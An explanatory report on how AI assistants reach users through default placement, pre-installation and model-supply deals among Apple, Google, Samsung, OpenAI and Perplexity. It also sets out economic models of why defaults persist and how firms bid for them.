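# Default placement contracts and the distribution of AI assistants

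## What is a default placement, and who decides which assistant a user meets?

An AI assistant is a general-purpose conversational product that a person uses directly, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Siri. People reach assistants through entry points such as a phone's side button, a wake phrase or a browser's search box. The default is whatever an entry point opens unless the user changes a setting. A distributor is a firm that controls an entry point, such as a phone maker, a mobile carrier, or the owner of an operating system, browser or messaging app. If the distributor did not make the assistant, the two firms can settle its position by contract. A default placement contract makes a product the default or gives it some other prominent position, often for money. Such contracts existed before AI assistants. Google spends about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine in browsers and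 on Android phones. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) takes this figure from the US court case over those payments.

Take someone in the United States who sets up a new iPhone in December 2026, in English. Once iOS 27, the current version of Apple's operating system, is on the phone, a prompt offers to turn on Siri AI, Apple's rebuilt assistant. A user who declines can turn it on later in the settings, according to Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27*. If she accepts, she will find Siri AI in at least six places, going by the list that Apple (2026) published when it introduced the product:

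- the spoken phrase "Hey Siri"
- the side button
- a swipe down from the Dynamic Island, the black cut-out at the top of the screen
- a Siri app that keeps past conversations
- a Siri mode in the Camera app
- Writing Tools, which work almost anywhere she types

Each of these is an access point, a particular way to reach an assistant. Safari's search box is another, because it sends her to Google by default and Google has built Gemini into its search engine (PPC Land, *Apple turns to Google Gemini for Siri AI*).

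ChatGPT is available on the same phone, but she has to seek it out. The Siri app opens on Siri and has a quick switch to ChatGPT (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*). Before Siri can pass anything to ChatGPT, though, she must turn on the ChatGPT extension in the settings. With Siri AI, she must then ask for ChatGPT explicitly before sending it a prompt, photo or file, and she cannot turn this step off (OpenAI, *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*).

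The Samsung Galaxy S26 comes with the company's own assistant, Bixby, along with Gemini and Perplexity, and the owner picks a preferred one in the settings, Android Authority reported at the launch. To open Perplexity with the side button, the owner has to download the app, log in and then follow six steps in the settings, according to Samsung (2026). Other brands have added a separate AI key. Ellis (2026), in *I turned my Android phone's annoying AI button*, says these keys are increasingly common because each brand wants to push its own AI services. She never used those services on her own phone and reprogrammed the key for other tasks.

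An assistant's placement can change after the phone is sold. Samsung launched the Galaxy S26 with a wake phrase for Perplexity, "Hey Plex", and removed it in the phone's first software update, according to Android Central's *Samsung already nuked the only cool thing about the Galaxy S26's AI*. Perplexity's chief executive said that it would come back under another name, and by June Samsung was instructing owners to say "Hey, Perplexity". Availability also depends on where the buyer lives. Apple held Siri AI back from iPhones in the European Union at first, and from China altogether, while it dealt with regulators.

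### The chain from developer to user

Four parties are involved in bringing an AI assistant to a user. A developer trains a model, and a firm turns the model into an assistant under its own brand. A distributor gives the assistant an access point, such as a button, and the user uses it to open the assistant. These roles are easy to confuse because one firm often holds more than one of them and users see only the brand name.

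Siri is the clearest case. In January 2026, Google and Apple announced a multi-year collaboration in which Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology and would help power Siri (Google, 2026). Apple still runs the resulting models on its own devices and servers. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reports that Gemini's role was in training the algorithms behind Siri AI. Google therefore supplies technology for an assistant whose brand, operating system and button Apple controls.

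| Assistant | Technology underneath | Brand | Control of the access point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri AI on an iPhone | Apple's models, based on Google's Gemini | Apple | Apple |
| ChatGPT inside Siri | OpenAI | OpenAI | Apple |
| Gemini on a Galaxy S26 | Google | Google | Samsung, on top of Google's Android |
| Bixby on a Galaxy S26 | Samsung, with help from Perplexity | Samsung | Samsung |

Control of an access point can be split between firms. In November 2026 a test version of Samsung's software added an action that automatically sends a prompt to an assistant as part of a routine, such as a morning news briefing. Siddiqui (2026), in *Samsung quietly expands Modes and Routines with AI and 7 presets*, tried it with both available assistants. Perplexity received the prompt and read its answer aloud without a tap. With Gemini, the prompt appeared on the screen but the user had to tap to send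 it, because Google's app blocks Samsung's request to do so. A news briefing that uses Gemini therefore works hands-free only if both Samsung and Google allow it.

### Five arrangements

The same assistant can get in front of a user in five ways, which differ in who gives up what.

A default placement determines what opens from one access point, such as Safari's search box, where Google is the default. Each access point has its own default, so a single device can have several defaults from rival firms. After the US government won its search case against Google, the court applied this distinction in rules that let device makers, carriers, browser developers and Apple choose a different default for each device and each access point, as Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* explains.

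Pre-installation puts an app on the device before sale, whether or not any button opens it. Samsung, for example, sells the Galaxy S26 with both Gemini and Bixby installed, but a long press of the side button can open only one of them. A default can also be an app the user downloaded, as when a Galaxy owner follows Samsung's instructions for Perplexity.

An exclusivity term in a contract stops a distributor from also carrying or promoting a rival's product. For example, a phone maker might take payment for one assistant and promise to load no other. A firm can also buy default status without exclusivity, which leaves the phone maker free to put a competitor on the home screen. According to the Department of Justice, the court has barred Google from contract terms that would prohibit a partner from distributing another firm's generative AI product at the same time.

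In model supply, one firm's model runs inside another firm's branded assistant, as Gemini does in Siri. The supplier gets no access point of its own. Users have no setting to change the model, and most would have no reason to know which one they are using. The supplier gains usage and presumably revenue, but it doesn't gain user accounts or get users into the habit of opening its own assistant.

A firm can also place its own assistant on its own device, as Apple does when it assigns Siri to the iPhone's side button. This involves no payment or contract, so rules about contracts don't apply, and the firm decides how far to let other assistants in. AppleInsider's *Siri AI is built to be replaceable by Claude or ChatGPT* (2026) found code in test versions of Apple's software that would let users replace Siri AI with a rival. The code shows that Apple has prepared for this option but does not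 commit Apple to offering it.

Actual deals combine these. Perplexity's arrangement with Samsung covers a wake phrase, the side button, links into Samsung apps such as Notes and Calendar, and a role in rebuilding Bixby.

### Why people stay with a default

A default is only a starting point, and the user can change it. Economists have three main explanations for why so many people don't.

A switching cost is the time, effort or loss of stored data involved in changing products. Samsung's six steps are a small switching cost, and losing a year of conversations saved in one assistant's app may be a larger one. Inattention is the failure to consider changing, even when the user would prefer another product. The remaining explanation is what people believe about the alternatives. An experience good is a product whose quality people can judge only after using it, so someone who has used only the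 default has to guess how good the others are.

Allcott and colleagues built all three into a single model of how people choose between Google and Microsoft's Bing, and the algebra shows how they differ. Time runs in two-week periods. Let Δq be how much better a user thinks the alternative is than her default, per period, and let σ be the one-off cost of switching. She values each period at a fraction δ of the one before it. A gain that recurs in every period is worth the gain divided by (1 − δ) today, so someone with no other leanings should switch when Δq is larger than σ(1 − δ). People do have other leanings, so let S(x) be the share of people whose personal taste for the default, also measured per period, is less than x. Finally, a fraction φ of users never think about the matter. The alternative's long-run share among people who started on the default is then

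(1 − φ) × S(Δq − σ(1 − δ)).

If φ and σ were zero and Δq equaled the true difference in quality, Δq*, the share would be S(Δq*). The default gains from φ being above zero, from σ being above zero, and from Δq being below Δq*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that another assistant would be worth 50 cents more to someone every two weeks than the one her side button opens, and that δ is 0.99. The gain is worth $50 to her today. If changing the setting costs her $20 worth of bother, she changes it, and if it costs $60 she doesn't. If the change is free but never occurs to her, she stays. She also stays if she considers the free change carefully but wrongly believes that the other assistant is worth 50 cents less, and in that case she is satisfied with her decision. Her mistake lasts in the model because Allcott and colleagues assume that people feel sure of their guesses and so see no point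 in experimenting.

These cases call for different remedies, even though the user stays with the default in each of them. A shorter path through the settings lowers the switching cost but does nothing for a person who never opens the settings. An inattentive user needs a point at which she has to decide. Requiring people to pick a product is called active choice, and a choice screen is the menu that regulators order for this purpose. If the menu appears during setup, it also deals with the switching cost. It does not help the user with the wrong belief, who will pick what she already has. She needs to use the alternative for a while. When Allcott and colleagues made people on Google choose, 1.2 percent moved to Bing, whereas a third of those who accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks kept it afterwards. They therefore proposed a delayed choice screen, in which the smaller rival is the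 default at first and the menu appears only after people have used it for a while. The obvious objection is that this temporarily imposes the rival on everyone who had good reason to prefer the leader.

The predicted effect of a remedy therefore depends on why the economist assumes people keep defaults. Chen and Schwartz (2025), in *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions*, assume that everyone knows how good the products are and that people differ only in their switching costs. Under these assumptions, a choice screen leads every user to the stronger product. They acknowledge that this result rests on special assumptions, and add that if people stick with a default because deciding is itself a burden, a menu that forces a decision may make them worse off.

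It is less clear which explanation fits assistants. Allcott and colleagues studied search on desktop computers and warn that switching costs could be higher on phones. Siri AI also draws on a user's messages, emails and photos. A rival without the same access may seem worse in a trial for reasons largely unrelated to its model, so even a fair test of an experience good depends partly on the access the distributor allows.

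### Using several assistants, and shutting rivals out

All this assumes that a person uses one product at a time. Multi-homing, the use of several competing products side by side, weakens a default because a rival that loses the default button can still keep the customer. Samsung's *Galaxy AI Expands Multi-Agent Ecosystem To Give Users More Choice and Flexibility* (2026) reports that nearly eight in ten people rely on more than two types of AI agent. The figure deserves little weight because it comes from internal research, Samsung gives no sample or method, and the company was announcing a phone with three assistants.

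Trying two search engines is much more common than dividing one's use between them. *Market or Markets?* (2024) analyzes data in which 23.3 percent of participants used both Google and Bing at least once, but only 1.8 percent of some 99,000 search sessions included both. Allcott and colleagues similarly found that only 6.6 percent of their participants did more than a tenth of their searches away from the default. People may behave differently with assistants, which vary more from task to task than search engines do, but a survey that asks only which assistants people have used can't show whether they divide their use.

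Multi-homing also affects whether default contracts amount to foreclosure, which in competition law means closing off so much distribution that rivals cannot compete effectively. A developer that is outbid for one default placement has not been foreclosed if plenty of others remain. The concern arises when a leading firm secures most of the outlets worth having, leaving rivals without the users from whom they would learn to improve. The European Commission found in 2018 that Google had foreclosed outlets to competing search engines on Android. In the American case, the court held that Google had kept its monopolies "through exclusive distribution agreements", in the words of its later *Memorandum Opinion*. If users readily open a second app, such contracts close off less of the market than they seem to.

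How much default placement matters for AI depends on how strongly defaults steer people toward one assistant over another, whether that steering concentrates AI use in a few firms, and whether those firms gain a say over safety, for instance by setting the conditions an assistant must meet to become the default. If defaults influence few people's choices, the worries about concentration and safety are much weaker, but they don't disappear, because a distributor such as Apple also runs the app store where people get the assistants they choose for themselves.

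## Which assistants reach users through which deals today?

Developers and distributors rarely publish their contracts. The public learns about deals for AI assistants from witnesses in the US search case against Google, company announcements, court filings, and press reports that often rely on unnamed insiders. Sworn testimony is the most reliable of these sources, and it gives the payment terms of one deal, between Google and Samsung.

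### Google and Samsung

Google began paying Samsung in January 2025 to pre-install the Gemini app. Peter Fitzgerald, Google's vice president of platforms and device partnerships, testified to this in April 2025, while the court was considering remedies for Google's search monopoly. Samsung's Galaxy S25, launched that January, was its first series with Gemini as the standard assistant, according to heise online's *For Gemini as a standard app*.

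Fitzgerald said Google pays a fixed monthly sum for every device that has Gemini pre-installed, plus a share of the revenue the placed product earns. The contract was to run for at least two years. Neither side disclosed the amounts. The phrase "enormous sum" appeared in headlines. NDTV's *Google admits paying enormous sum of money to Samsung to preinstall Gemini* reports that David Dahlquist, a lawyer for the Justice Department, used it in court. The department had an interest in making the payments sound large.

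Press accounts of the testimony differ on which revenue Google shares. An early version of Bloomberg's story, published in The Star as *Google paid Samsung 'enormous sums' for Gemini AI app installs* (2025), mentions only advertising inside the app. NDTV, which relied on Bloomberg, mentions only subscriptions. Nylen's later version, under the same title, covers a second day of testimony and lists both. Hers is probably right, since she reported the story for Bloomberg and had more testimony to draw on. The difference mattered little at first, because the Gemini app carried no ads in April 2025 and only subscriptions could have produced revenue to share. With ads in the app, Samsung would also earn money from people who use Gemini for free.

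Google had been working on these terms for at least ten months before the first payment. In March 2024 emails that the US Department of Justice used as a trial exhibit, Google's Sameer Samat told colleagues that Samsung was still excited. He thought it was waiting for a written proposal with a "bounty", meaning a fixed payment, and a revenue share. Another message mentions eligibility criteria and redemption mechanisms, which suggests the companies were also discussing an offer for phone buyers, perhaps a free subscription period.

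It is disputed whether Samsung was free to carry rival assistants from the start. According to the *Memorandum Opinion*, Google told the court that it had already removed the terms the court had found exclusionary, and it accepted a ban on exclusive deals that would cover the Gemini app. The plaintiffs argued in the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) that Google's exclusionary contracts were continuing and that Google had used its position to stifle competition in generative AI. Samsung did put Perplexity on its next flagship, the Galaxy S26, but that phone came out after the court had barred exclusive terms, so it does not show what the original contract allowed.

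Google and Samsung signed another agreement on April 19, 2025, days before the hearing began. It applied only in the United States, covered the six months to September 30, and set separate payments for each access point and each device, as PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling* recounts from the court's findings. It was too short to be the contract Fitzgerald described. Separate payments make it easier for a phone maker to sell Google one position on one model and keep the others for another company.

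The two years that Fitzgerald described end in January 2027, and the court has since limited Google to one-year terms for revenue-share payments. Neither company has published a successor contract, so the current price and duration are unknown. Gemini has kept its place on Samsung's devices. Mehrotra (2026) reported in *Samsung's Galaxy Z Fold 8 gets Google's Gemini Intelligence* that Samsung's new folding phones got Gemini Intelligence, a set of Google AI features, in July 2026, before Google's own Pixel 11 did. Early access to features helps a phone maker sell phones, so Google may be offering more than cash for the position.

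### Samsung and Perplexity

Much less is public about Samsung's deal with Perplexity. Samsung has announced what Perplexity gets on the Galaxy S26, but neither company has said who pays whom, how much, or for how long. The deal is not exclusive, since Gemini is on the same phones.

Even who pays whom is hard to guess, because the arrangement combines two types of deal. A developer would normally pay the phone maker for a placement such as a wake phrase, but the phone maker would normally pay the developer for model supply, which is closer to what Perplexity does in helping to rebuild Bixby. The two payments could cancel out, leaving little or no money to change hands.

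On the phone itself, Perplexity has a weaker position than Gemini on the side button but in some places a stronger one inside Samsung's software. Siddiqui tested a ready-made news briefing that works hands-free only after the owner switches it to Perplexity, which implies that Samsung made Gemini the default even for a task that Perplexity can complete and Gemini can't.

Samsung is also still developing its own assistant. Diaz (2026) reported rumors in *AI Agent Bixby?* that the company is testing a version of Bixby that carries out tasks on the user's behalf. If that version ships, Samsung will have an in-house product to assign to its button if Google's payments stop or shrink.

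Farooqui (2026), in *Apple's Siri AI troubles prove Samsung's messy multi-AI strategy was right*, argues that the gaps in Siri AI's launch in the European Union and China vindicate Samsung's use of several assistants. The comparison is partly fair, because a phone maker with several suppliers loses less when one of them can't launch in a country. European iPhone owners could still download ChatGPT or Gemini as ordinary apps, but they lost an assistant that works across the whole phone. A second supplier would fill that gap only if Apple gave it the same access.

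### Apple and OpenAI

Apple and OpenAI announced their partnership in June 2024, and ChatGPT became available through Siri that December. When Siri couldn't answer a general-knowledge question well, it could offer to send the question to ChatGPT. Apple also put ChatGPT into its writing tools, its image generator and Visual Intelligence, which answers questions about what the camera sees.

Apple and OpenAI reportedly didn't pay each other for ChatGPT's placement in Siri, but Apple takes a cut of new ChatGPT subscriptions sold through its ecosystem. These terms appear in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly mulls taking Apple to court over ChatGPT's Siri integration* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report. OpenAI reportedly hoped the iPhone's settings would lead users to paid subscriptions worth billions of dollars a year. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month when the deal began, so $2 billion a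 year would have required more than eight million subscribers, before Apple's cut.

OpenAI did not get the revenue it had hoped for from its deal with Apple. An unnamed OpenAI executive told Bloomberg in May 2026 that Apple had not "even made an honest effort" and had asked OpenAI to take a leap of faith without explaining how it would bring in customers. OpenAI had expected deeper integration in more Apple apps and a prominent place within Siri. It hired an outside law firm to consider its options, including a formal notice of breach of contract.

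A breach claim requires a broken promise, and there is little public evidence of one. Siegler, in *OpenAI Picks An Apple Fight*, doubts that Apple's lawyers would have agreed to guarantee a position or a minimum level of use, and suspects that both sides had loose expectations that the product never met. The executive's "leap of faith" remark fits that reading, since people don't usually describe a written guarantee that way. In September 2026 OpenAI made a similar complaint in a court filing, reported in AppleInsider's *ChatGPT as an extension in Siri dramatically underperformed, says OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's disappointment is therefore on the record, but the alleged breach still rests on anonymous sources.

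That filing came in a lawsuit over whether the deal is exclusive. In August 2025, the social network X and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued Apple and OpenAI. JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit* describes their claim that Apple and OpenAI had an exclusive arrangement that broke competition law. xAI also alleged that Apple had refused its request for an integration of its own, according to MacRumors' *Apple and OpenAI Must Face xAI Lawsuit Over Siri Integration* (2025).

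Apple and OpenAI both told the court that no exclusivity deal exists. In its filing, Apple described OpenAI as its first partner and said it was "widely known" that Apple intended to add others (MacRumors, *Apple Files Motion to Dismiss xAI Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Deal*, 2025). As defendants, both companies had a motive to say this. But the OpenAI executive who complained to Bloomberg also said the partnership was never meant to be exclusive, at a time when OpenAI was looking for grounds to act against Apple. The contract was therefore probably non-exclusive. ChatGPT was still the only outside assistant in Siri for nearly two years, so rivals such as xAI gained nothing from Apple's freedom to add them.

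The court never ruled on whether Apple's conduct was lawful. In September 2026 xAI and X asked the judge to dismiss their claims against Apple but kept those against OpenAI. According to Constantin (2026), in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims*, the filing includes no terms, and nobody has said what the parties agreed to.

### Apple and Google

Apple and Google announced their multi-year model supply agreement on January 12, 2026. Their joint statement gives no price. Gizmodo's *If you plan to get an iPhone in the fall* repeats a figure of $1 billion, which press reports in 2025 described as roughly what Apple would pay each year. Neither company has confirmed those reports.

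In this deal the distributor, Apple, pays the developer, Google, whereas Google pays Samsung. Google also pays Apple to be the default search engine in Safari, about $20 billion in 2022, which is far more than the reported price of Gemini.

Google was apparently not the only candidate. Siegler recounts earlier reports that Apple preferred Anthropic's models after an internal comparison, but that the two sides couldn't agree on terms. OpenAI's executive said his company hadn't wanted the work because it felt burned by the first deal and Apple "can dictate terms". Siegler finds this explanation odd and reads it as a dislike of Apple's terms. These accounts come from people with reasons to flatter their own side, but if they are even partly right, the choice of model for hundreds of millions of phones depended on commercial terms as well as quality.

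Siri AI reached the public with iOS 27 on September 14, 2026. Apple added more Siri AI tools in its 27.2 updates on October 26 (Washenko, 2026, *Apple adds more Siri AI tools in its 27.2 system updates*). Viticci (2026), who had used a test version for a month by July, wrote in *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy* that it was a much better Siri and that its new chatbot abilities would seriously threaten OpenAI.

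That threat comes partly from how the two deals interact. OpenAI's place in Siri was valuable because the old Siri couldn't answer many general questions and offered to send them to ChatGPT. A Siri built with Google's help can answer them itself, so the placement is worth less even if Apple keeps its deal with OpenAI.

### What iOS 27 lets other assistants do

Before Apple presented iOS 27, the press expected the company to open Siri to many rivals. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, described a feature named Extensions. Any AI provider could add support for it, and users would then choose which service replaced Apple's own in Siri, the writing tools and the image generator. Apple would collect its usual fee when someone subscribed to a service such as Claude through the App Store.

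Pritchard (2026), in *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance*, noted with some disappointment that Apple did not mention the feature when it presented the new system in June. The test versions that followed had only the switch between Siri and ChatGPT in the new Siri app. 9to5Mac tried the switch and found that ChatGPT appeared as an option even when the user had not turned on its extension in the settings.

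The choice also reset when the app closed, so a user who had picked ChatGPT and returned to the same conversation was talking to Siri again. Neither assistant could see the other's part of the conversation. Siri wouldn't know about a trip the user had planned with ChatGPT, and ChatGPT wouldn't know what the user then told Siri. 9to5Mac couldn't tell whether the reset was a bug or intended, and found no way to make ChatGPT the permanent choice. If Apple keeps this design, users who prefer ChatGPT will have to choose it again each time they reopen the app.

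MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) describes Model Delegation, a mechanism in iOS 27's private code that would let Claude appear as a Siri extension, as ChatGPT does. Outside developers have no permission to use private code, so Anthropic can't add Claude to Siri until Apple opens the mechanism. For now, people reach Claude on an iPhone through its own app.

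### Firms that place their own assistants

Several of the largest access points belong to firms that put their own assistants there.

Google has the widest range of placements. It shows AI-written answers in its search engine, offers Gemini inside the Chrome browser, and makes Gemini the assistant on its Pixel phones. In the search case, the plaintiffs objected to several such placements, including Gemini in Chrome's address bar. They also objected to Android's Circle to Search, which looks up whatever a user circles on the screen, and AICore, which runs Google's AI models on the phone. They asked the court to stop Google from favoring its own products in this way, but the court refused, finding no legal or factual basis for such a ban.

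Microsoft puts Copilot in Windows and in its Edge browser, and in January 2024 it announced a Copilot key for new PC keyboards. Firms such as Dell and Lenovo make the PCs, but Microsoft sets the key's default function, which owners can change in the settings. Copilot has relied mainly on OpenAI's models, with some of Microsoft's own, so many people who have never opened ChatGPT have used OpenAI's technology through Copilot.

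Meta places Meta AI in the search bars and chat lists of WhatsApp, Instagram, Messenger and Facebook. WhatsApp alone has more than three billion users, so this may be the largest placement of any assistant. Meta AI runs on the company's own models, and WhatsApp has no setting to replace it with another assistant. Other developers have reached WhatsApp users through accounts intended for businesses. Meta moved to bar general-purpose assistants from using these accounts, and competition authorities in Europe intervened.

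Amazon's Echo speakers come with Alexa. Amazon announced a rebuilt version, Alexa+, in February 2025. It uses Amazon's models and models from Anthropic, in which Amazon is a major investor. Rival assistants have very few ways to reach users on a speaker without a screen. An Echo owner who prefers Gemini will probably have to buy a different speaker, whereas a phone owner can install another app alongside the default.

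### Who controls the main access points

| Access point | Who chooses the assistant | What opens first | Whose model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone side button and "Hey Siri" | Apple | Siri AI | Apple's, based on Google's Gemini |
| Siri app on the iPhone | Apple; the user can switch to ChatGPT | Siri AI | Apple's, based on Gemini; OpenAI's after a switch |
| Standard assistant on a Galaxy phone | Samsung, which Google pays; the owner can change it | Gemini | Google's |
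| Perplexity's wake phrase on a Galaxy S26 | Samsung | Perplexity | Perplexity's own and other firms' |
| Bixby's wake phrase on a Galaxy phone | Samsung | Bixby | Samsung's, with help from Perplexity |
| Google's search page | Google | Google's AI answers | Google's |
| Gemini button in Chrome | Google | Gemini | Google's |
| Copilot key and taskbar in Windows | Microsoft; the owner can reassign the key | Copilot | OpenAI's and Microsoft's |
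| Search bar in WhatsApp and Instagram | Meta | Meta AI | Meta's |
| Echo speaker | Amazon | Alexa+ | Amazon's and Anthropic's |

Six firms choose which assistant opens at these ten access points. At eight of the ten, the firm has chosen an assistant under its own brand. The other two belong to Samsung, whose deal with Google is the only one here in which a developer is known to pay cash for placement. So far, firms have more often used positions they already own than bought default placement by contract.

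Control over models is more concentrated in one respect, because Google's technology is behind what opens first at five of the ten, including the main assistant on both iPhones and Galaxy phones. Someone who switches between the two brands may still be using a version of the same model. But Apple decides how to train and run its own version, so Google can't simply change how Siri behaves.

Counting rows is crude because it gives a Bixby wake phrase the same weight as Google's search page. Market shares would be better, but the available ones come from interested parties. In its complaint, xAI put Apple at 65 percent of US smartphones and OpenAI at 80 percent of generative AI chatbots, and it needed both shares to be high to show monopoly power. Siegler, who had no stake in the lawsuit, also calls ChatGPT the leading consumer AI product.

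If that is right, OpenAI has the most popular assistant but controls none of the access points in the table. It reaches iPhone owners through Siri, on Apple's terms, and everyone else mainly because they seek it out. OpenAI is reportedly developing its own hardware with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, which would let it choose the assistant on that device.

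## Why would a firm pay to be the default?

Default status is worth the number of users it brings in multiplied by the profit on each of them. People who would have chosen the product anyway don't add to that value. Google's payments to Samsung make sense if enough Galaxy owners use Gemini only because the side button opens it, and if Google earns enough from them now or later.

### A worked example

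The numbers in this example are invented. A phone maker sells 100 million phones and auctions the right to be their default assistant for one year. Forty percent of the owners, or 40 million people, use whichever assistant is the default. Of the other 60 million, 50 million choose the incumbent's assistant and 10 million choose the rival's, regardless of the default. The incumbent earns $10 a year from each user and the rival earns $6.

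The incumbent will have 90 million users if it wins and 50 million if it loses. It can therefore bid up to $400 million, or $10 for each of the 40 million extra users. The rival can bid up to $240 million, so the incumbent wins at just over that amount and ends up nearly $160 million better off than if it had lost.

A contract that sets the price of default placement as a share of revenue can make the price look smaller. The incumbent earns $900 million from its 90 million users, so a $240 million payment is about 27 percent of its revenue. But 50 million of those users would have come without the default. The 40 million who came because of it bring in $400 million, so the incumbent pays 60 percent of the revenue the default adds.

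Product quality doesn't appear in these bids. Chen and Schwartz point out in *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions* that when nearly everyone uses one product or the other, both firms gain the same number of users by winning. A better product is then no reason in itself to bid more, and the outcome depends on how much money each firm makes per user. Chen and Schwartz also show that the winner is the firm whose victory gives the two firms the higher combined profit. In the example, that profit is $960 million if the incumbent wins and $800 million if the rival does. The $160 million difference equals the gap between the two firms' highest bids.

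Now suppose that the rival's assistant would improve with use. After a year as the default, it would be good enough to win over 15 million of the people who currently choose the incumbent. In the following year the rival would earn another $90 million and the incumbent would lose $150 million. The rival can therefore bid up to $330 million. The incumbent can bid up to $550 million, because winning also keeps the rival from improving. The incumbent wins at just over $330 million, so the phone maker collects more and the rival's assistant does not improve.

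The prospect of a better rival therefore widens the gap between the bids, because each user who switches is worth more to the incumbent than to the rival. To win, the rival would need later gains from people who aren't the incumbent's customers. If improving its assistant brought in 27 million people who use no assistant today, they would be worth $162 million, and the rival could narrowly outbid the incumbent. It would also need investors willing to advance the money.

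The value of the default also depends on what the phone maker would do without the contract. Suppose the rival can't bid, and the phone maker would otherwise show owners a menu. If 30 million of the 40 million owners would pick the incumbent from the menu, buying the default adds only 10 million users, and the incumbent will pay at most $100 million.

### Hovenkamp's model of search defaults

The example assumes that the incumbent earns more per user, but *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* (Hovenkamp 2024, forthcoming in the Journal of Law and Economics) derives this from a model of two search engines, a leader and a laggard.

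Each person in the model uses one engine, while advertisers can use both. Searching is free, so the engines compete for users on quality. The quality that users perceive is

V + ηX − hα.

V is the quality of the underlying technology. X is the engine's share of users, and η is how much its algorithm improves with use. α is its ad load, which covers anything that helps advertisers but harms users, such as more ads, more tracking or distorted results. h is how much users mind the ad load. People have different tastes, and t is how much someone loses by using the engine that suits her least. Anyone who uses the engine that is not the default incurs a switching cost, σ.

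The leader's share of users is then

X₁ = ½ + [Δ − h(α₁ − α₂)] / [2(t − η)],

where the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the leader and the laggard. Δ is the leader's advantage in technology, plus σ if the leader holds the default or minus σ if the laggard does. A default thus has the same effect on market share as making the other engine's technology worse by σ.

Dividing by t − η makes small switching costs matter. If t is 1 and σ is 0.1, the default would add 5 percentage points to its holder's share when use doesn't improve the engines (η = 0). If η were 0.8, it would add 25 points, because each person who stays makes the default engine slightly better and the other slightly worse, which leads more people to use the default.

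Those figures are for fixed ad loads, but the engines would change how many ads they show. The leader can show more without losing its lead, and the laggard has to show fewer to keep its users. In the simplest version of the model, where advertisers' demand is a straight line, these changes cancel four-fifths of the shift, so a shift of 25 points becomes 5. The leader takes most of its benefit as advertising revenue, and a small change in market share can come with a large change in how many ads people see. Revenue per user in this version rises with the square of an engine's share, so a leader with only 56 percent of users would earn $10 per user for every $6 per user that the laggard earned.

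Whether users lose depends on how strongly the engines learn. When the leader holds the default everywhere, its users get better results but see more ads. The laggard's users bear the switching cost and get worse results, and seeing fewer ads doesn't make up for it. Users as a whole lose whenever η is no more than two-thirds of t. They gain if η is close enough to t, because learning is then so valuable that people are better off sharing one engine. Hovenkamp thinks this is unlikely for search, since most research suggests that extra data helps less and less as an engine grows. When he adds these diminishing returns to the model, the leader's default does more harm, because a user who moves improves the leader's results very little but worsens the laggard's a lot.

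Giving the laggard the default everywhere would also make users worse off in the short run, usually by more than giving it to the leader, because most users prefer the leader. But a laggard's default on one small browser can help users, because the leader responds by cutting its ads for everyone, including the majority on other browsers who face no new switching cost. In one of Hovenkamp's worked cases, users gain overall if fewer than a sixth of them use the browser where the laggard is the default. A newcomer is also more likely to enter the market if it can expect to hold a default itself, and less likely if the leader will hold it. Hovenkamp therefore doubts that rules eliminating defaults altogether would be wise.

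His model also shows why a choice screen may seem to achieve little. An extension adds people who never leave the default, like the 40 million in the example. Most of them would have chosen a strong leader from a menu anyway, so replacing the incumbent's default with a menu moves only 10 million people, whereas giving the default to the rival moves 40 million. A small change after regulators impose a menu may therefore mean that the rival is weak, possibly because earlier contracts kept it weak, and doesn't prove that defaults have little effect.

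Apart from that extension, Hovenkamp assumes that everyone has the same switching cost. When Chen and Schwartz let it vary between users, the weaker firm sometimes wins the auction. A firm that holds the default raises its ad load until showing more ads would drive away too many users. If most people can switch easily, the stronger firm reaches that limit sooner, so the default may be less profitable for it than for the weaker firm. Whichever firm wins usually offers users a worse deal than the loser does, because it can rely on the people who find switching hard.

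Bhargava, Kramer and Wipusinawan (2025), who apply their analysis to chatbots as well as search engines, find that defaults do more harm where products improve little with use. Where products improve a lot, the default can lead its holder to invest more in quality, because the firm is surer of having enough users to repay the investment. Hovenkamp studies the firm without the default, whose investment falls. Both could happen at once, giving users a better leading product but fewer serious alternatives.

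### The case for paid defaults, and the replies

Winning an open auction doesn't show that a leading firm's product is better, though the firm can argue that it does. In the example, the incumbent would win with a worse product as long as it earned more from each user. Eight economists and lawyers, including Jacques Crémer and Amelia Fletcher, predicted in ProMarket, a competition-policy publication at the University of Chicago, that Google would probably win open auctions for search defaults even without exclusive contracts. Kshirsagar (2025), in *Will GenAI Break Google's Dominance in Search*, names Microsoft and possibly Meta or Amazon as the other firms that could afford to bid.

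Santesteban, a consultant who has worked for an opponent of Google, adds that Google can pay for defaults out of its search profits, at prices that OpenAI or Perplexity may be unable to match for long. Even a rich firm loses money if it pays more than the position is worth, so wealth alone doesn't explain a high bid. Wealth does matter if the default protects the profits that made the firm rich, like the $150 million in the example, or if the rival's bid depends on future earnings and investors won't fund it.

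The distributor could choose the better product despite a lower bid. In the original example, the phone maker would gain from doing so if the rival's assistant added more than $160 million to the phone maker's own profit, for instance through extra phone sales. Chen and Schwartz note that Apple claims to choose the best search engine for iPhone buyers, and that a distributor that really does so would bring the auction closer to users' interests. Distributors probably have only a weak incentive to do this for assistants, since few people can judge one before they buy the phone.

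Defaults also make a device work well out of the box. The group in ProMarket accepts this and notes that people don't want to pick a search engine every time they open a browser. This is a good reason to have a default, but a phone maker that wants satisfied customers has that reason even if no one pays it.

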